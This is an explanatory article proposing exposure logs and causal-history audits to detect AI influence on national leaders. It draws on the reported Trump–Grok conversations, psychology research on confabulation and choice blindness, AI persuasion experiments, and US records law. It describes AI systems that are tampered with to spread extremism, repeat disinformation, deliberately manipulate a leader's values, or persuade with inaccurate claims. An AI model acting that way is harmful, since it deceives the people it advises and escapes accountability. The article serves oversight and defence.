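# Recording and Auditing What Reaches AI-Advised Leaders

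## Why someone would record what reaches a leader

An exposure log is a dated record of the information and arguments that reach a leader, noting where each item came from and who or what altered it on the way. If the leader's priorities later change, a causal-history audit uses the log to find out which items produced the change and how. The two are proposed as a safeguard for governments whose leaders take advice from AI systems. They address the worry that such advice could change what a leader wants, and that nobody, including the leader, could tell afterwards whether the leader had learned something or been deceived. Governments already keep some of the material a log would need, and engineers know how to store records so that tampering can be detected. Nobody has built the full scheme, and nobody appears to have published a complete design.

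### The request for President Trump's chatbot records

The matter became practical in the United States in early October 2026, when TIME reported on a previously undisclosed Oval Office meeting in December 2025 between President Donald Trump and Elon Musk. According to the passage Goddard quotes in *How Trump Uses AI Chatbots* (2026), Trump spent hours asking Grok, Musk's AI chatbot, about his presidency and legacy. Trump was then ordering missile strikes on Venezuelan boats that he alleged were smuggling drugs, and he asked how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured their president, Nicolás Maduro. An official who was present told TIME that Grok's answer described Maduro as repressive and deeply unpopular and predicted that many Venezuelans would celebrate his downfall. US forces seized Maduro the next month, and people celebrated in the streets. Officials said Trump came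 away thinking Grok was ingenious.

On 28 October two Democratic members of Congress, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, wrote to Trump about it. Their letter, published by House Judiciary Democrats (2026), covers everything the president, his staff or his advisers had typed into a chatbot as part of their official duties, along with the chatbot's replies. It names ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity as well as Grok. Raskin and Garcia argued that federal records law makes all of this public property. They asked the White House to preserve it and to give them a closed-door briefing by 11 November on how the president used AI, what security rules applied, and whether outside companies could see the conversations. They did not, at this stage, ask to read the conversations. The request also had a political side. Cortellessa noted in *House Democrats Demand Trump Preserve Grok AI Chats After TIME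 Report* (2026) that the two were in line to chair the House Judiciary and Oversight Committees if their party won the House that November.

A White House official told Politico that the White House "preserves all required records", according to Wilkins in *Democrats Trying to Get Hold of Trump's Grok Conversations* (2026). That leaves open whether the White House counts Trump's conversations with Grok as required records.

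Wilkins wrote that Grok had evidently convinced the president he would be a hero. The news agency AFP reported more cautiously, in a story published as The Korea Times' *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (2026), that no evidence had emerged that the chatbot determined the operation. AFP's account is the better one. A saved transcript would establish what Trump asked and what Grok answered, for which the only source at present is one unnamed official. To establish whether the answer influenced him, an investigator would also need to know what else he had heard about Maduro in those weeks from generals, advisers, television and friends. Raskin and Garcia wanted chatbot transcripts preserved, but an exposure log would cover these other sources too.

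The two lawmakers gave three reasons for their request. The first was that chatbots make mistakes. They cited an intelligence report about a Chinese ship supposedly carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The US military was preparing to intercept the ship when officials found that the report's author had relied on a chatbot that had misidentified the cargo. The second was the risk of leaks, since Trump had discussed a possible operation against an ally of China on a system whose owner has large business interests in China. The third, which is the most relevant to an exposure log, was that whoever controls a chatbot can change it and so influence everyone who consults it, without being in the room. House Judiciary Democrats pointed to Musk's changes to Grok in 2025 to stop it giving "politically correct" answers, after which Grok praised Hitler.

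Outsiders can also influence what a chatbot says without owning it. In the 2026 midterm campaign, AI tools from Google and Microsoft repeated falsehoods from a Russia-linked fake video about a Senate candidate in Texas, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. A voter who asked one of those tools about the candidate would have had no reason to suspect that the answer drew on a Russia-linked source.

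Other leaders besides Trump use chatbots or have aides who do. Ulf Kristersson, as prime minister of Sweden, said in August 2025 that he often used AI tools such as ChatGPT for a second opinion. In November 2026 an aide to the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, asked ChatGPT for comments on a draft speech; the government said that none of ChatGPT's suggestions went into the speech Burnham gave. EconoTimes' *Downing Street Says Aide Sought ChatGPT Feedback on Speech Draft* reports that the public learned of this because a fellow passenger on a train took photographs. Most such uses will have no witness. AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* observes that an official who asks a chatbot to summarise a policy area lets it determine what to show and what to leave out. The minister who reads the resulting paper may never learn that a chatbot was involved.

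### How advice could damage a leader's values

So far the danger is mostly wrong facts and hidden interests. The case for also watching a leader's values comes from AI safety, the study of how AI systems could do serious harm. In 2018, researchers in that field began arguing that human values are comparable to machine-learning systems, which are programs that learn from examples.

Such programs often fail in situations unlike their examples, a problem known as distributional shift. They also fail on adversarial examples, which are inputs someone has deliberately found that cause mistakes. For instance, an image classifier may label a photograph of a cat as a dog after changes too faint for a person to notice. People also acquired their values in a limited range of circumstances, and there is no obvious reason those values should work well for every input. The strong form of this claim is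 that human judgement works only within a small region of possible situations and goes wrong in most others. This is much more pessimistic than the familiar view that human judgement is sound apart from a few rare faults.

An AI system that sincerely tried to help could still push a leader out of that region. It might give her so much new power, so quickly, that moral habits formed under older limits gave no usable guidance. It might find options that some part of human motivation cannot resist, as video games and social media already do to a lesser degree. If she asked it to work out what she wants most, it could search until it found something she approved of very strongly, but that approval might come from a flaw in her values, just as a classifier can be most confident about a doctored picture. It could also, on request and in good faith, give her a moral argument that was wrong but extremely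 persuasive. Some of this would happen without AI, since new technology has always unsettled people. The fear is that AI will bring unsettling inventions faster than anyone learns to handle them.

Any rival with an AI system and something to gain could deliberately try to corrupt a leader's views. The attacker has an easier job than the defender, because an attacker can check whether the leader has adopted the desired view, and its system can practise against that test and improve. A defender has no comparable test, because it is unclear how to tell manipulation from useful information. Cutting the leader off from all outside contact would keep manipulators out, but it would also stop the leader from learning anything. Even human visitors would have to be kept away, since any of them might be repeating what another party's AI had composed. Defence is harder still for thoughtful people whose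 values are complicated and unsettled, because they don't know exactly what to push for and what to protect, as someone with simple aims does.

Other researchers replied that people, unlike image classifiers, can reason explicitly, notice that a situation is strange, and distrust a first reaction. They accepted that quick intuitions may well fail in unfamiliar surroundings, but argued that explicit reasoning has coped with a world very different from the one in which humans evolved, whereas classifiers fail on pictures almost identical to those they get right. The rejoinder was that intuition and reasoning can err in the same direction, as they do when people reason towards a conclusion they already want. Cults and conspiracy theories win people over despite both, through human effort alone, and a capable AI system could put in much more effort.

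Recent evidence slightly supports the rejoinder. *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, reports a randomised trial in which 50 practitioners of causal inference chose the option an AI agent had been randomly assigned to favour in 86% of their analytical decisions, even though they were trained and reasoning explicitly. However, both options were defensible each time, so going along with the agent was not a mistake, and the choices concerned methods of analysis, which are very different from a person's values.

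Another reply agreed, as almost everyone does, that some inputs make people act in ways they would reject on reflection, and that good deliberation is harder than manipulation. It questioned how urgent the problem is, since researchers also have to work out how to make an AI system try to do what its user intends, and whether remedies from machine-learning security would work for people at all. These objections bear more on how researchers should spend their time than on whether a leader's office should keep better records.

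A classifier that mislabels a cat has made an error, but if a person's values are themselves the standard, it is hard to say what would count as an error in them. The usual answer is to look at how the values changed. People endorse some ways of changing their minds, such as learning and argument, and would be angry to discover that their minds had been changed in other ways. If that is right, how a value changed matters as much as what it changed to, so someone needs to have kept a record of the change.

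The political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo (2026) raises a rival worry in *What Happens When AI Is the President's Advisor?*, warning that AI may amplify leaders' existing biases and return their own assumptions to them with "the authority of objective analysis". Heads of government are badly placed to resist this. Presidents have reason to discount dissent, because some of the people around them really do want to sabotage them, and after a career of victories they tend to trust their own judgement. The Grok session fits this worry at least as well as it fits the fear of corrupted values. Trump was already using force against Venezuela when he asked his question, and the reported answer made a further step look popular. An investigation that starts only after a leader's priorities change could miss a case like this, because an adviser that confirms what the leader already thinks may never change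 those priorities.

### Log, wait, look back

In the simplest version of the proposal, an office logs what reaches the leader as it arrives and leaves the log alone until the leader's priorities change markedly. Somebody then goes back through the entries to find out what produced the change. The logging has to start early because nobody knows in advance which conversations will matter. Reviewing the log later also means that nobody has to decide on the spot whether a conversation is manipulative, which defenders find very hard. An auditor may still find that judgement hard, but can make it with months of material to compare and knowledge of the outcome.

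A hypothetical minister chairs the cabinet committee that divides up new spending. In early January she tells her colleagues that public health has first claim on new money. By the end of June she ranks border security above it and proposes to move funds from hospitals to border posts. The table lists some of what reached her in between.

| Month | What reached the minister | What lay behind it |
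|---|---|---|
| January onwards | A daily news digest from the office chatbot | Several hundred articles, from which the chatbot picked ten |
| February onwards | Weekly talks with a new aide who cares about the border | The aide's own reading, and a chatbot the aide uses to prepare |
| March | A briefing paper reporting that irregular crossings had risen by a fifth | Border agency figures, a first draft by an AI model, an official's edits |
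| April | A phone call from a minister in a neighbouring country | Unknown |
| May | Late-night conversations with a chatbot on her private phone about what a state owes its citizens | The training and instructions that the chatbot's maker gave it |

An information channel is any route by which information or argument reaches a leader, and every route in the table is one. An exposure is one occasion when she received something through a channel, so the digest alone accounts for well over a hundred. The aide, the foreign minister and the two chatbots are interlocutors, because she exchanges views with them. The briefing paper is an exposure without an interlocutor. The right-hand column gives each item's upstream chain, meaning the sources, people and AI systems that shaped it before it reached her. Provenance is the record of that chain. The April call has an upstream chain but no provenance,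 because nobody in her office wrote down who had briefed the caller.

Her office could easily log the digest and the briefing paper, but the private phone is an unlogged channel, meaning that what reaches her through it never enters the log. Coverage is the share of her real exposures that the log contains. If 1,000 items reached her and the log holds 700, coverage is 70%, and the 300 missing items may include the ones that mattered. An aide with something to hide might want to delete an entry in July, so the log should be tamper-evident, meaning that an auditor can detect any later alteration or deletion. A foreign intelligence service or a political opponent would also want to read the log. To prevent this, the office could keep a sealed log, which is stored in encrypted form and which nobody can read until set conditions are met.

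There is something to audit only if a leader has undergone a priority shift, which is a marked change in what they treat as important. Suppose that travellers were bringing in a dangerous infection and the minister thought border checks were the quickest way to protect the hospitals. Public health would still come first for her, and only her choice of means would have changed. Her priorities have shifted if she now wants a controlled border for its own sake and will accept worse hospitals to get it.

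A causal-history audit of that shift could reach several conclusions. It might find that most of the shift came from the March paper, which showed her that crossings had risen and led her to decide, on reflection, that she had been neglecting something that mattered. That would be legitimate value change, meaning change produced by a process the person could properly accept. But the auditors might find that the digest had dropped nearly every story about hospitals since February, or that the chatbot on her phone had kept bringing up a crime that frightened her. They would then suspect manipulation, which is influence that changes someone by means other than giving them good reasons, though philosophers dispute the exact definition. In any of these cases, if a colleague asked the minister about the shift in July, she would very likely mention the March figures.

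## Why the leader's own account is not enough

Auditors probably can't tell what caused the minister's shift from her own account alone. Interviewing her is the easiest way to investigate, since she took part in every conversation and an interview takes an hour. If she says the March briefing paper changed her mind, she may well be right. But she would probably say the same if the real cause were the news digest or the chatbot on her phone, because a briefing paper full of figures is the kind of thing that ought to change a minister's mind.

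### The reasons people give

The best-known argument against trusting people's accounts of what influenced them is in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977). Nisbett and Wilson reviewed experiments in which researchers had deliberately changed how people behaved, and compared the true cause with the one those people reported. They concluded that people often cannot say what influenced a judgement. When asked to explain one, people may work out a plausible cause and report that, without recalling their own thinking. Their explanations tend to be right when the true cause is conspicuous and plausible, and wrong when it is neither.

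In one of these experiments, people with a fear of snakes watched slides while listening to what they believed was their own heartbeat. The sound sped up at a slide that warned of an electric shock, but never at pictures of snakes. Afterwards, they went closer to a live boa constrictor than others who knew the sound was only noise. Yet when the researchers asked how frightened they were of snakes, their answers showed no change.

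Another experiment is closer to the minister's case. In 1970 Bem and McConnell had people write essays against their own opinions while believing that they had freely chosen to, which tends to move a writer's opinion towards the essay. They then asked the writers what they thought now and what they had thought a week earlier. The writers' opinions had moved substantially, but they reported that they had held the new opinion all along. A comparison group remembered its earlier opinions accurately. Outside the laboratory, many people's wishes about medical treatment similarly change over the years, and most of them believe that they always wanted what they want now. A leader could therefore sincerely deny any shift, so an auditor would need evidence from the time, such as what the minister told her colleagues in January.

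Critics replied that Nisbett and Wilson had never defined the mental processes that people supposedly cannot report, and that several of the studies behind the claim used the wrong statistical tests. Their reanalysis of one of those studies found that its subjects did have some access to their own reasons. They thought researchers should ask under what conditions people have such access, rather than whether they have it at all. This is a good reply to the sweeping version of the claim, but the case for an exposure log requires only that a sincere and fluent explanation can be wrong.

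### Defending answers they never gave

Later experiments tested this more directly by getting people to explain choices they had not made. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs of women's faces, asked which face was more attractive, then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons. In three rounds out of 15, they used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead. People failed to notice 87% of these swaps at the time, according to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, and some justified their choice with features that only the rejected face had. Psychologists call this failure to notice the swap choice blindness.

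People can also fail to notice when their moral opinions have been reversed, and may even defend the reversed version. For *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with 12 statements on a nine-point scale. Some people rated general principles and others rated current controversies, such as whether the government should be allowed to monitor email to fight terrorism. When they turned the page over, a hidden strip of paper came away, which reversed the meaning of two statements but left the ratings unchanged. The researchers then asked people to read out and explain some of their answers. 69% accepted at least one reversed answer as their own, and 53% argued unequivocally for the opposite of an opinion they had given moments before. People who described their moral views as strong were no better at noticing. Those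 who felt strongly about a particular statement noticed more often, but people still missed nearly a third of the reversals when their original rating was at either end of the scale.

Hall's group then tried the method on 113 voters during the 2010 Swedish general election, secretly switching about seven of each voter's 12 policy answers (Hall, Strandberg and colleagues, 2013, *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*). The voters corrected only 22% of the switched answers they were asked to justify, and 92% endorsed a final tally that put them in the opposing political camp. Their voting intentions moved an average of 16 points on a 100-point scale towards the false tally, against less than 2 points in a comparison group. One in ten went from firmly supporting one coalition to firmly supporting the other. The most quoted result, that 48% were open to changing sides, is weaker than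 it looks because it includes 12% who were undecided throughout.

Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017) did not find the effect on votes when they ran a similar experiment before Argentina's 2015 presidential election, reported in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*. They tested 56 people in the streets of Buenos Aires and 3,106 online. People missed 60% of the switched answers in the street and 55% online, so choice blindness itself replicated. But nobody in the street who had favoured a candidate changed sides. Online, 5% did, against 3.9% in a group whose answers had not been switched, a difference small enough to be chance. Some people in the street said they felt too strongly about the other party to vote for it. People were also less confident in the switched answers even when they let them stand, which suggests that they had partly noticed the switch.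 In the United States, false feedback made voters see themselves as more open to rival candidates, but *Depolarizing American voters* notes that this change may have been momentary and that the feedback was flattering.

These experiments provide only limited evidence of how easily people change their minds. They depended on trickery, not argument, and participants reasonably trusted a form they had just filled in. Many may also never have had firm opinions, although Hall and colleagues found it hard to believe that this was true of half their participants on issues then prominent in the Swedish news. These limits matter less for an audit, because the experiments still show that people can give coherent reasons for a position when those reasons played no part in how they came to it.

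Explaining a new position can also make it last. Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, used a tablet that moved two of each person's political answers to the opposite side of the scale. Half of the 140 participants only had to confirm their answers, while the others also had to explain them. Participants corrected about half of the altered answers. A week later their opinions still leaned towards the false ones, and the shift was considerably larger among those who had given explanations. A second experiment with 232 people produced the same results, and found that people with better analytical skills corrected more of the changes, but people who were more involved in politics did not. If this carries over to real changes of mind, interviewing a leader to collect evidence may strengthen the position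 she is asked to explain, whatever first produced it.

### Influence from AI that people do not notice

The first experiments on this kind of AI influence tested writing assistants, which suggest text as a person types. For *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society, and gave some of them an assistant set up to favour one side. The assistant affected the opinions in the posts, as rated by 500 independent judges, and shifted the opinions the writers gave in a survey afterwards. *Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of how people write with AI, reports that opinionated assistants often have this effect without the writer noticing. A leader who drafts a speech with such an assistant will remember writing it, and could easily mistake the assistant's argument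 for her own.

Warning people that a text came from an AI system may not solve this problem. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. That research concerned finished messages, so it does not settle whether a warning would help someone writing with an assistant.

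### How far a conversation moves people, and for how long

Researchers have also measured how much people's views change when an AI system openly argues for a position. The largest set of experiments, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), had 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom talk to one of 19 AI models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. Models told simply to be as persuasive as they could moved people 8.3 points more than a comparison group, and models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved them 10.6 points more. Conversation was also 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model.

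Two of the results matter particularly for an audit. Adapting the argument to the individual added less than one point, so a leader's opinions could move even if no one had studied her weaknesses. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. The most persuasive conversations were full of factual claims, and one would feel much like a good briefing to the person having it.

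The 2026 experiments compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the issues and researched them in advance. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI systems moved them by 4.6 points more. The AI systems' advantage seems to come from how much they wrote. An AI reply averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers held AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The number of checkable claims a persuader made predicted success better than the number of accurate claims.

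Participants were poor at telling true claims from false ones. The share of false claims in a conversation barely correlated with whether they thought their partner had lied or made things up (0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match). False claims were linked to a feeling of having learned a lot as strongly as true ones. This is a problem for anyone relying on a leader's own account, because a leader who reports having learned something may have been misinformed.

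Most of the effect fades. In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of the shift produced by one model, GPT-4o, remained after a month. Hackenburg and colleagues questioned 2,782 participants from the 2026 experiments again after five to ten months. The effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. In a separate experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to donate to charity, but four and a half months later neither had a detectable effect on a new donation.

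Based on these figures, a single short conversation in February would have little effect by July, which is a reason not to attribute a large shift to one conversation. But the minister often talked to the chatbot on her phone, and Hackenburg and colleagues say that researchers still need to test whether repeated conversations sustain the effect or add to it. Fading also does little to help if a leader acts quickly, for example by ordering a military strike on the afternoon of a persuasive conversation.

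### Value judgments in real conversations

In those experiments, the researchers had instructed the AI to persuade. The main source of evidence from ordinary use is *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of about 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. The study looked for conversations that could lead people to form false beliefs, make value judgments that were not really their own, or act against their values. Claude did the rating so that no researcher had to read private conversations.

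The second category, which Sharma and colleagues call value judgment distortion potential, is the closest to a leader's priorities. It arises when a user hands moral judgments over to the AI. The table gives Anthropic's published frequencies.

| Level | What the user does | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | Occasionally asks for the AI's opinion on values, but keeps the final say | 1 in 70 conversations |
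| Moderate | Regularly lets the AI decide what is right or wrong | 1 in 210 |
| Severe | Systematically hands over moral judgment | 1 in 2,100 |

Severe cases are rare, and they involved users who asked for verdicts. These users wanted to know whether they were in the wrong, or what sort of person someone else was, and they usually accepted the reply. Many of these exchanges were about romantic relationships, but one group of severe cases included judgments of public figures and institutions and plans for dealing with opponents. Politicians make such judgments and plans as part of their ordinary work.

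These rates are per conversation, so they don't translate easily into a risk for one person. A leader who had ten conversations a day would have 3,650 in a year, and at the average rate, one or two would be severe and about 17 moderate. But Anthropic found that the pattern mostly involves people who seek such guidance repeatedly, so a particular leader might have none of these conversations or many.

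The ratings are also approximate. Sharma and colleagues report that more than 95% of Claude's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, so many moderate cases could still have been rated severe or mild. The ratings also measured only the potential for harm. When Sharma and colleagues looked for signs that harm had occurred, they found distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, distorted actions in 0.018%, and no distorted value judgments.

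They warn against taking this as good news. Their method could detect such a case only if the user recognised the harm and mentioned it in the same conversation, which someone who hadn't noticed their values changing would not do. The study has the same weakness as an interview with the minister, because both depend on the affected person knowing what happened. Users' ratings are no more reliable as a warning. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion, and those who had adopted false beliefs and apparently acted on them still rated the conversations favourably.

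### Senior officials and deep values

None of these experiments tested a minister, a general or an intelligence chief. Their subjects were mostly paid online volunteers, students and passers-by. The subjects closest to expert decision-makers were the causal-inference practitioners who mostly followed an AI agent's arbitrary preference, but their decisions were technical. Studies of AI use in general don't fill the gap either. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, distinguish asking an AI system for information from adopting its answer in an important decision with little checking. They find that most studies record what people intend or say they do, and that hardly anyone has studied how repeatedly relying on AI affects a person's ability to think for themselves.

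Leaders may be harder to influence than the people in these experiments. They know more about policy, and AI's advantage over human persuaders was somewhat smaller among people who already knew the issue well (5.4 points, against 7.0 among those who knew less). They also have advisers who may contradict the chatbot, and public commitments that make it harder to change their minds. But politicians are practised at giving good reasons for whatever position they hold, and the Swedish experiments suggest that giving reasons helps a false position last.

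There is even less evidence on deep values. People in the Swedish park missed reversed moral principles about as often as reversed opinions on current controversies, so the principles did not seem better protected. The Argentine voters, however, kept their party loyalties even after defending policies they had rejected minutes before. Almost all the other results concern agreement with one position at a time, which could completely miss a change in priorities. For example, the minister may agree as strongly in June as she did in January that hospitals need more money, and still move that money to the border.

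## What governments already record

An auditor who could not rely on the minister's account would next look for records that her government keeps for other reasons, and there are usually plenty. Governments log who visits a leader and file the papers that reach the leader's desk, and intelligence agencies note which sources lie behind their reports. They keep these records to document decisions, protect secrets and leave evidence for historians, so the records cover formal channels fairly well but informal ones badly.

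### Meetings, calls and visitors

The White House has kept a daily diary of the president's activities since the 1960s. A diarist compiles it from Secret Service logs, the switchboard's list of calls and the president's schedule. Entries give the time to the minute, the names of those present and, for each phone call, whether the president placed or received it. The diary is close to a list of exposures, but it contains almost nothing about what anyone said. If the minister had such a diary, it would show that a colleague from a neighbouring country rang her in April and how long they talked, but not that he talked about the border.

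Calls between a president and a foreign leader leave a better record, because National Security Council staff usually listen in and write a memorandum of the conversation. A call on a private mobile phone may bypass both the switchboard and the note-takers.

The Secret Service also logs the people it clears to enter the White House, with the time and the name of the person they are visiting. The Obama and Biden administrations voluntarily published most of these entries some months after each visit. The first Trump administration stopped doing so, and outsiders had little means of forcing it to continue, because the federal appeals court in Washington had ruled in 2013 that the Freedom of Information Act, the main US law on public access to government documents, does not cover logs of visits to the president's own office. Visitor logs also leave out the people a leader sees most. An aide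 with a permanent pass is not logged as a visitor, so the new aide who talked to the minister every week would not appear.

British ministers have less choice about publication. Government departments publish lists of ministers' meetings with outside people and organisations, usually every quarter, giving the date, the name and a short statement of purpose. The lists omit meetings with a minister's own officials and advisers. Under the Ministerial Code, which sets out the conduct expected of ministers, a minister who ends up discussing official business with no official present, such as at a party or on holiday, should pass anything significant back to the department. This rule is unusual because it covers the content of informal conversations, but it depends on the minister noticing that something significant was said.

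### Papers and their sources

The White House staff secretary controls the documents that go to the president. Before a memo reaches the Oval Office, the staff secretary's office sends it to advisers with an interest in the subject and collects their comments. The president's decisions and handwritten notes come back through the same office, and the White House Office of Records Management files them.

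This file would help an audit more than any other existing record, because it can show who commented on a paper and what they changed, which is part of the upstream chain. It would not necessarily show that one of them had used a chatbot to write the first draft. It also covers only documents that take the official route. In 2017 Politico reported that a deputy national security adviser had given Trump a printout of a fake 1970s Time magazine cover, an internet hoax, that warned of a coming ice age.

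American intelligence agencies have the most developed rules on provenance. Intelligence Community Directive 206, last revised in 2015, applies to the finished analysis that agencies circulate to policymakers. Analysts must cite their sources in endnotes. They must also describe anything that affects a source's reliability, such as its access to the facts, possible bias or the age of its information. Where it helps, they add a summary of how strong the sources are overall and which ones the main judgments depend on.

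If the minister's March briefing paper had followed these rules, an auditor could have traced the rise in crossings to the border agency's figures and checked them. The rules are less helpful for finding out why the paper stressed crossings, because an analyst could let an AI model choose which of 20 reports deserved the reader's attention and still cite every source correctly.

### Private contacts with foreigners

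Americans with access to classified information must report some of their private relationships. Under Security Executive Agent Directive 3, in force since June 2017, they must report any unofficial contact with a known or suspected foreign intelligence service. They must also report continuing relationships with foreign nationals that involve affection, personal obligation or the exchange of personal information, whether in person, by phone or online. They do not have to report casual contacts.

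This is the existing scheme most like an exposure log, because it starts from the concern that someone may be trying to influence an official. But a report identifies the person and the kind of relationship, and leaves out most of what the two discussed. The directive does not apply to the president or vice president. It also covers only contact with people, so an official who befriended an engineer at a foreign AI company might have to report the friendship, but could talk to that company's chatbot every night without having a foreign contact to report under this rule.

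### The fight over the president's records

The Presidential Records Act of 1978 determines what happens to the diary, the staff secretary's files and the president's messages, but the Justice Department now regards the Act as unconstitutional. Until the 1970s, presidents owned their papers and took them when they left office. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Authority to Regulate Presidential Recordkeeping* (2026) describes how that ended. After Richard Nixon resigned over Watergate, he reached an agreement that would have let him keep his Oval Office tapes and eventually have them destroyed. Congress took control of the tapes by statute in 1974, and the Supreme Court upheld that law in 1977. The 1978 Act then made the official records of all future presidents public property.

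The Act covers material in any medium that the president, the vice president and their staff create or receive in the course of their duties. It excludes purely private material, such as a journal. A president must ensure that deliberations as well as decisions are adequately documented. Under a 2014 amendment, anyone in the White House who conducts official business on a private messaging account must copy the message to an official account, or forward it there within 20 days. A president may destroy records that no longer have any value, but must first get the written views of the Archivist of the United States, who runs the National Archives. If the Archivist refers the matter to Congress, the president must wait 60 days but may then destroy the records.

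A sitting president has exclusive control over who sees the records. The public can request them starting five years after the president leaves office, but the president can hold back some kinds, including confidential requests for advice and the advice given, for up to 12 years. Courts, congressional committees and later presidents can sometimes see records sooner.

On 1 April 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, concluded that the entire Act is invalid. Its opinion, *Constitutionality of the Presidential Records Act* (2026), gives two reasons. The first is that Congress has only the powers the Constitution gives it, and none of them extends to a president's papers. The Office accepted that Congress may seek documents that help it legislate, but saw no legislative purpose in preserving records for posterity. It also reasoned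 that Congress may regulate agencies because it creates them, but did not create the presidency. The second reason is the separation of powers, under which the Office argued that Congress could no more expropriate the president's papers than the Chief Justice's. By custom such opinions bind the executive branch, but they do not bind the courts.

The next day the White House counsel, David Warrington, issued new guidance to staff. Staff still had to preserve work-related material and could not permanently delete emails. But they needed to keep a text message only if it was the sole record of a decision or government action, or contained information not available elsewhere. A White House spokeswoman told The Daily Signal, in *Trump White House to Preserve Records Despite DOJ Opinion*, that Trump would "maintain a rigorous records retention program".

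Two groups of plaintiffs sued in April, first the American Historical Association and the watchdog American Oversight, then the Freedom of the Press Foundation and Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington. Judge John Bates of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled on both cases on 20 May. In his *Memorandum Opinion* (2026), he found a substantial risk that the government was no longer fully complying with the Act for electronic records that staff create on personal devices, records that the president or vice president personally creates, and records that the president discards.

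Bates reasoned that almost no text messages would survive under the guidance. It encouraged staff to write up anything unique in a text as an email or memo, after which the text was no longer unique and they could delete it. If an exposure log allowed the same practice, an auditor would lose a great deal, because a summary contains what the recipient thought was important, and a persuasive message may have worked through something the recipient never thought worth noting.

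Bates held that the Act is probably constitutional, partly because the Constitution lets Congress make rules for federal property. The dispute is largely about whether presidential records are federal property. The Office of Legal Counsel relied on the long history of private ownership, and an appeals court once held that Nixon's papers had belonged to him. The government later paid his estate $18 million. But Congress took Nixon's papers after he had created them, whereas later presidents took office knowing that their official records would belong to the public. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Office did not address Congress's power over federal property, which may be the best argument for the Act. Bates also pointed out that presidents had complied with the Act for almost 50 years, including Trump in his first term.

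The injunctions took effect on 26 May. According to Law & Crime's *'Established a substantial risk'*, they bind the White House Office, chief of staff Susie Wiles, and many other offices and officials, but not Trump or Vice President JD Vance. In the case brought by the press foundation, Bates's *Order* (2026) requires staff who conduct official business on Signal or WhatsApp to send copies to an official account.

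The government appealed on 2 June. Bates then paused the rest of the case but left the injunction in force, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Historical Association v. Trump*. At the appeal hearing on 16 October, D.C. Circuit judges repeatedly pressed the government's lawyer to say what limits a president's authority over his own work documents, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Questions Trump Records Ownership Claim*. The Clearinghouse's copy of the district court docket, last updated on 16 November, shows no ruling on the appeal. NPR's *Do Americans own the president's papers?* (2026) suggests that the case could reach the Supreme Court.

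These rules may not cover Trump's conversations with Grok. At the May hearing the government conceded that records a president creates on a personal device would usually have historical value, but that the new guidance did not cover them and White House systems would not save them automatically. If Trump used a personal phone, his questions to Grok are neither covered nor saved automatically, and the injunctions do not bind him. The 20-day rule may not apply either, because the Act defines electronic messages as communications between individuals. The general definition of a presidential record is broader and could well include a chatbot conversation about official business, as Raskin and Garcia argue. The lawsuits concern text messages and the disposal of records, so they may not settle whether it does.

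Even if a president followed the Act perfectly, an auditor would have little to use at the time. The government told Bates that nobody could request the records of 2026 for at least eight years. He answered that they would exist then only if they were preserved now. An audit that might lead a president to reconsider a decision would need access within months, and under the Act only the president can grant that access.

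### When a chatbot conversation becomes a federal record

Federal agencies follow a different law, the Federal Records Act. On 21 August 2026, William Fischer, the government's acting chief records officer, sent agencies the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* as memo AC 11.2026. Under the guidance, whether a prompt or an answer is a federal record depends on what happens to it, so using an AI platform does not by itself create one.

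The memo reasons from the statute, which defines a federal record as information that an agency makes or receives in the course of public business and that it preserves, or ought to preserve, as evidence of its activities or because the information is valuable. A conversation with ChatGPT or Claude can fall outside this definition if it is stored only on the company's servers, because the agency has not necessarily received it. For the conversation to become a record, the agency would normally have to download it, or otherwise capture it in its own systems, and use it for official purposes.

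Next, the agency considers how people used the material. The National Archives considers material more likely to be a record if, for example, officials relied on it to make a decision, circulated it or used it in official business. Saved prompts are likely to be records if staff shared them or used them officially. An AI summary that serves as the official account of a meeting is also likely to be a record.

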